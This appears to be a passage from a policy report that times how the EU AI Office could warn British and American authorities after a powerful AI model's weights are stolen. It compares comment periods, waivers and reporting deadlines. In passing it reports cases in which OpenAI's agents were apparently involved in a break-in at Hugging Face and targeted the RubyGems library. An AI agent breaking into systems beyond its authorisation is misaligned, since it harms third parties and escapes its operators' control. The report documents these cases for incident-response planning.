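| 18 | Lawyers rule out Article 78(5) and choose a summary | Article 78 does not restrict non-confidential information | Nobody yet | Nothing |
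| 22 | Staff ask for comments on the summary | Hearing, as in the SEP case | Company B | Draft summary |
| 38 | A senior official approves the summary | As at hour 18 | Nobody yet | Nothing |
| 40 | The office warns London | As at hour 18 | UK AISI | Summary |
| 44 | The office warns Washington through ENISA | As at hour 18 | CISA | Summary |
| 58 | Company B signs the waiver for London but refuses it for Washington | Provider's consent | AI Office | Signed waiver |
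| 64 | The office sends London the details | Waiver | UK AISI | Model's name and size, ways to recognise its files, addresses the thieves used, test results |
| 72 | Washington asks for the details, and the office has to refuse | None available | CISA | Nothing more |

The summary might read: "Thieves have copied a powerful AI model and can run it without safeguards. The model can break into widely used business software. Install security updates now, and ask hosting companies to report unusual rentals of AI chips." This advice is sound but gives hosting companies little idea of what to look for.

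The waiver takes longest. The table assumes that Company B's lawyers negotiate it for 48 hours, from hour 10 to hour 58, and that staff then need four hours to remove other companies' secrets and two to deliver the rest. London therefore gets the details at hour 64, with eight hours of the three days left. Company B refuses to let Washington have them because it fears its test results will help an American rival.

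### The first 72 hours with an arrangement

The arrangements name Britain's data protection regulator and CISA as the formal recipients, with UK AISI and CAISI as their advisers. This assumes that CISA counts as a regulatory authority, which a court might dispute.

| Hour | Decision | Legal route | Recipient | Content sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Company B reports the theft | Article 55 | AI Office | First incident report |
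| 8 | The duty officer declares an emergency | Procedure in the arrangements | Nobody yet | Nothing |
| 9 | Staff fill in the emergency form and ask for comments | Three-hour hearing | Company B | Completed form |
| 13 | A deputy approves the form, and staff ask for comments on the technical details | Six-hour hearing | Company B | Technical passages for sharing |
| 14 | The office sends both governments the form | Article 78(5) | The data protection regulator and CISA, with their advisers | Model's name and size, what it can do, protective advice |
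| 20 | A deputy approves the technical details | Article 78(5) | Nobody yet | Nothing |
| 24 | The office sends the details by secure channels | Article 78(5) | The same bodies | For London, the same details as in the first version. For Washington, everything except the test results |

Staff start selecting the technical passages at hour 9 and take four hours. Company B then has six hours to comment, approval takes one hour and secure delivery takes four, so the passages arrive at hour 24. Both governments then have two full days to use the details before hour 72.

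Company B can still object to sending anything to Washington, but its consent is no longer necessary. The office deals with the objection by removing the test results, which American officials do not need in order to look for the stolen files. If Company B persuaded a court to suspend the transfer, the times in the table would no longer hold.

### Which hours an arrangement saves

The arrangement gets the first warning to London 26 hours sooner. Giving Company B less time to comment saves nine of those hours, and not needing lawyers to choose a route saves eight. The AI Office could save most of the 26 hours without any foreign government's signature by agreeing on a three-hour comment period with providers in advance, writing a template and putting a lawyer on call. With these steps but no arrangement, the summary would reach London at hour 15, an hour later than the form would under the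 arrangement. Washington would get the summary at hour 19, because it would still go through ENISA.

The arrangement makes a bigger difference to what the office can send. With it, the first message can name the stolen model, London receives the details 40 hours sooner, and Washington receives details it would otherwise not get. A waiver signed in advance could also achieve much of this, if it covered thefts and named both governments.

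Once the arrangement is in place, the slowest step is Company B's report, which takes six of the 14 hours, and even that is an optimistic estimate.

### If the provider waits for the deadline

The Code gives a signatory five days (120 hours) to report the theft of a model's weights. If Company B used all 120 hours, every later step would be delayed by 114 hours.

| Hours after discovery | Prompt report, no arrangement | Prompt report, arrangement | Report at the deadline, no arrangement | Report at the deadline, arrangement |
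|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to London | 40 | 14 | 154 | 128 |
| Warning to Washington | 44 | 14 | 158 | 128 |
| Details to London | 64 | 24 | 178 | 138 |
| Details to Washington | Company B refuses | 24 | Company B refuses | 138 |

Nothing would happen in Brussels during the first 72 hours. That wait delays London's warning by more than four times the hours the arrangement saves. An official with limited time should therefore put at least as much effort into getting providers to phone early as into negotiating with London.

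Company B might be breaking the law by waiting, because the five days are an outer limit and do not entitle a company that already has the facts to delay its report. Its lawyers may want to wait because they fear the report will count against the company. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat reporting as an admission of wrongdoing, but doubts whether this will hold in practice.

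All these figures start when Company B discovers the theft. In the real cases, OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in at Hugging Face to find out that its agents were involved, and at least six weeks in the Medicare case. If Company B also took nine days, the thieves would have had the model for 216 hours before the first row of the table.

### Signs of failure

The AI Office may not notice that its warning has failed, because a recipient can acknowledge the warning and do nothing. The Office should phone each recipient a few hours later to ask what they have done.

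If the recipient asks which model or software the warning is about, the office has probably removed too much. Specific details mattered in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI read Hugging Face's public account and contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It made the connection three days later, when the two companies compared stolen credentials and found that some matched. The name of one of OpenAI's servers had also turned up in Hugging Face's investigation. If the companies had compared such details on 17 July, they might have made the connection that day.

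Another bad sign is that the recipient has forwarded the warning several times and nobody has acted on it. This can happen even inside one company. When the monitoring tool raised its alert on 27 June, the staff on call found the agents' message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp its significance. The office should ask who can order hosting companies to be contacted or servers to be disconnected. If nobody can name that person, the warning has gone to the wrong place.

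Possible signs of a leak include a journalist quoting the office's text and the thieves abandoning their servers soon after the warning goes out. The second is weak evidence, because the thieves might have moved anyway. The office can make leaks easier to trace by giving each government a slightly different wording. If it suspects a leak, it should hold back any details it has not yet sent and tell Company B, which may have to change its defences.

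The office may also learn about an incident from the press, which Virkkunen admits has happened. For example, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software library, in May. The Commission told Euractiv in September that the AI Office knew about the incident but had received no formal report. OpenAI disputes how serious it was and says it could not confirm that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

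For each incident, the office should record when it first heard and from whom. If it first heard from a newspaper, it should ask the provider that day what else the provider has found, and tell the UK and US governments that it has not yet received the provider's account.
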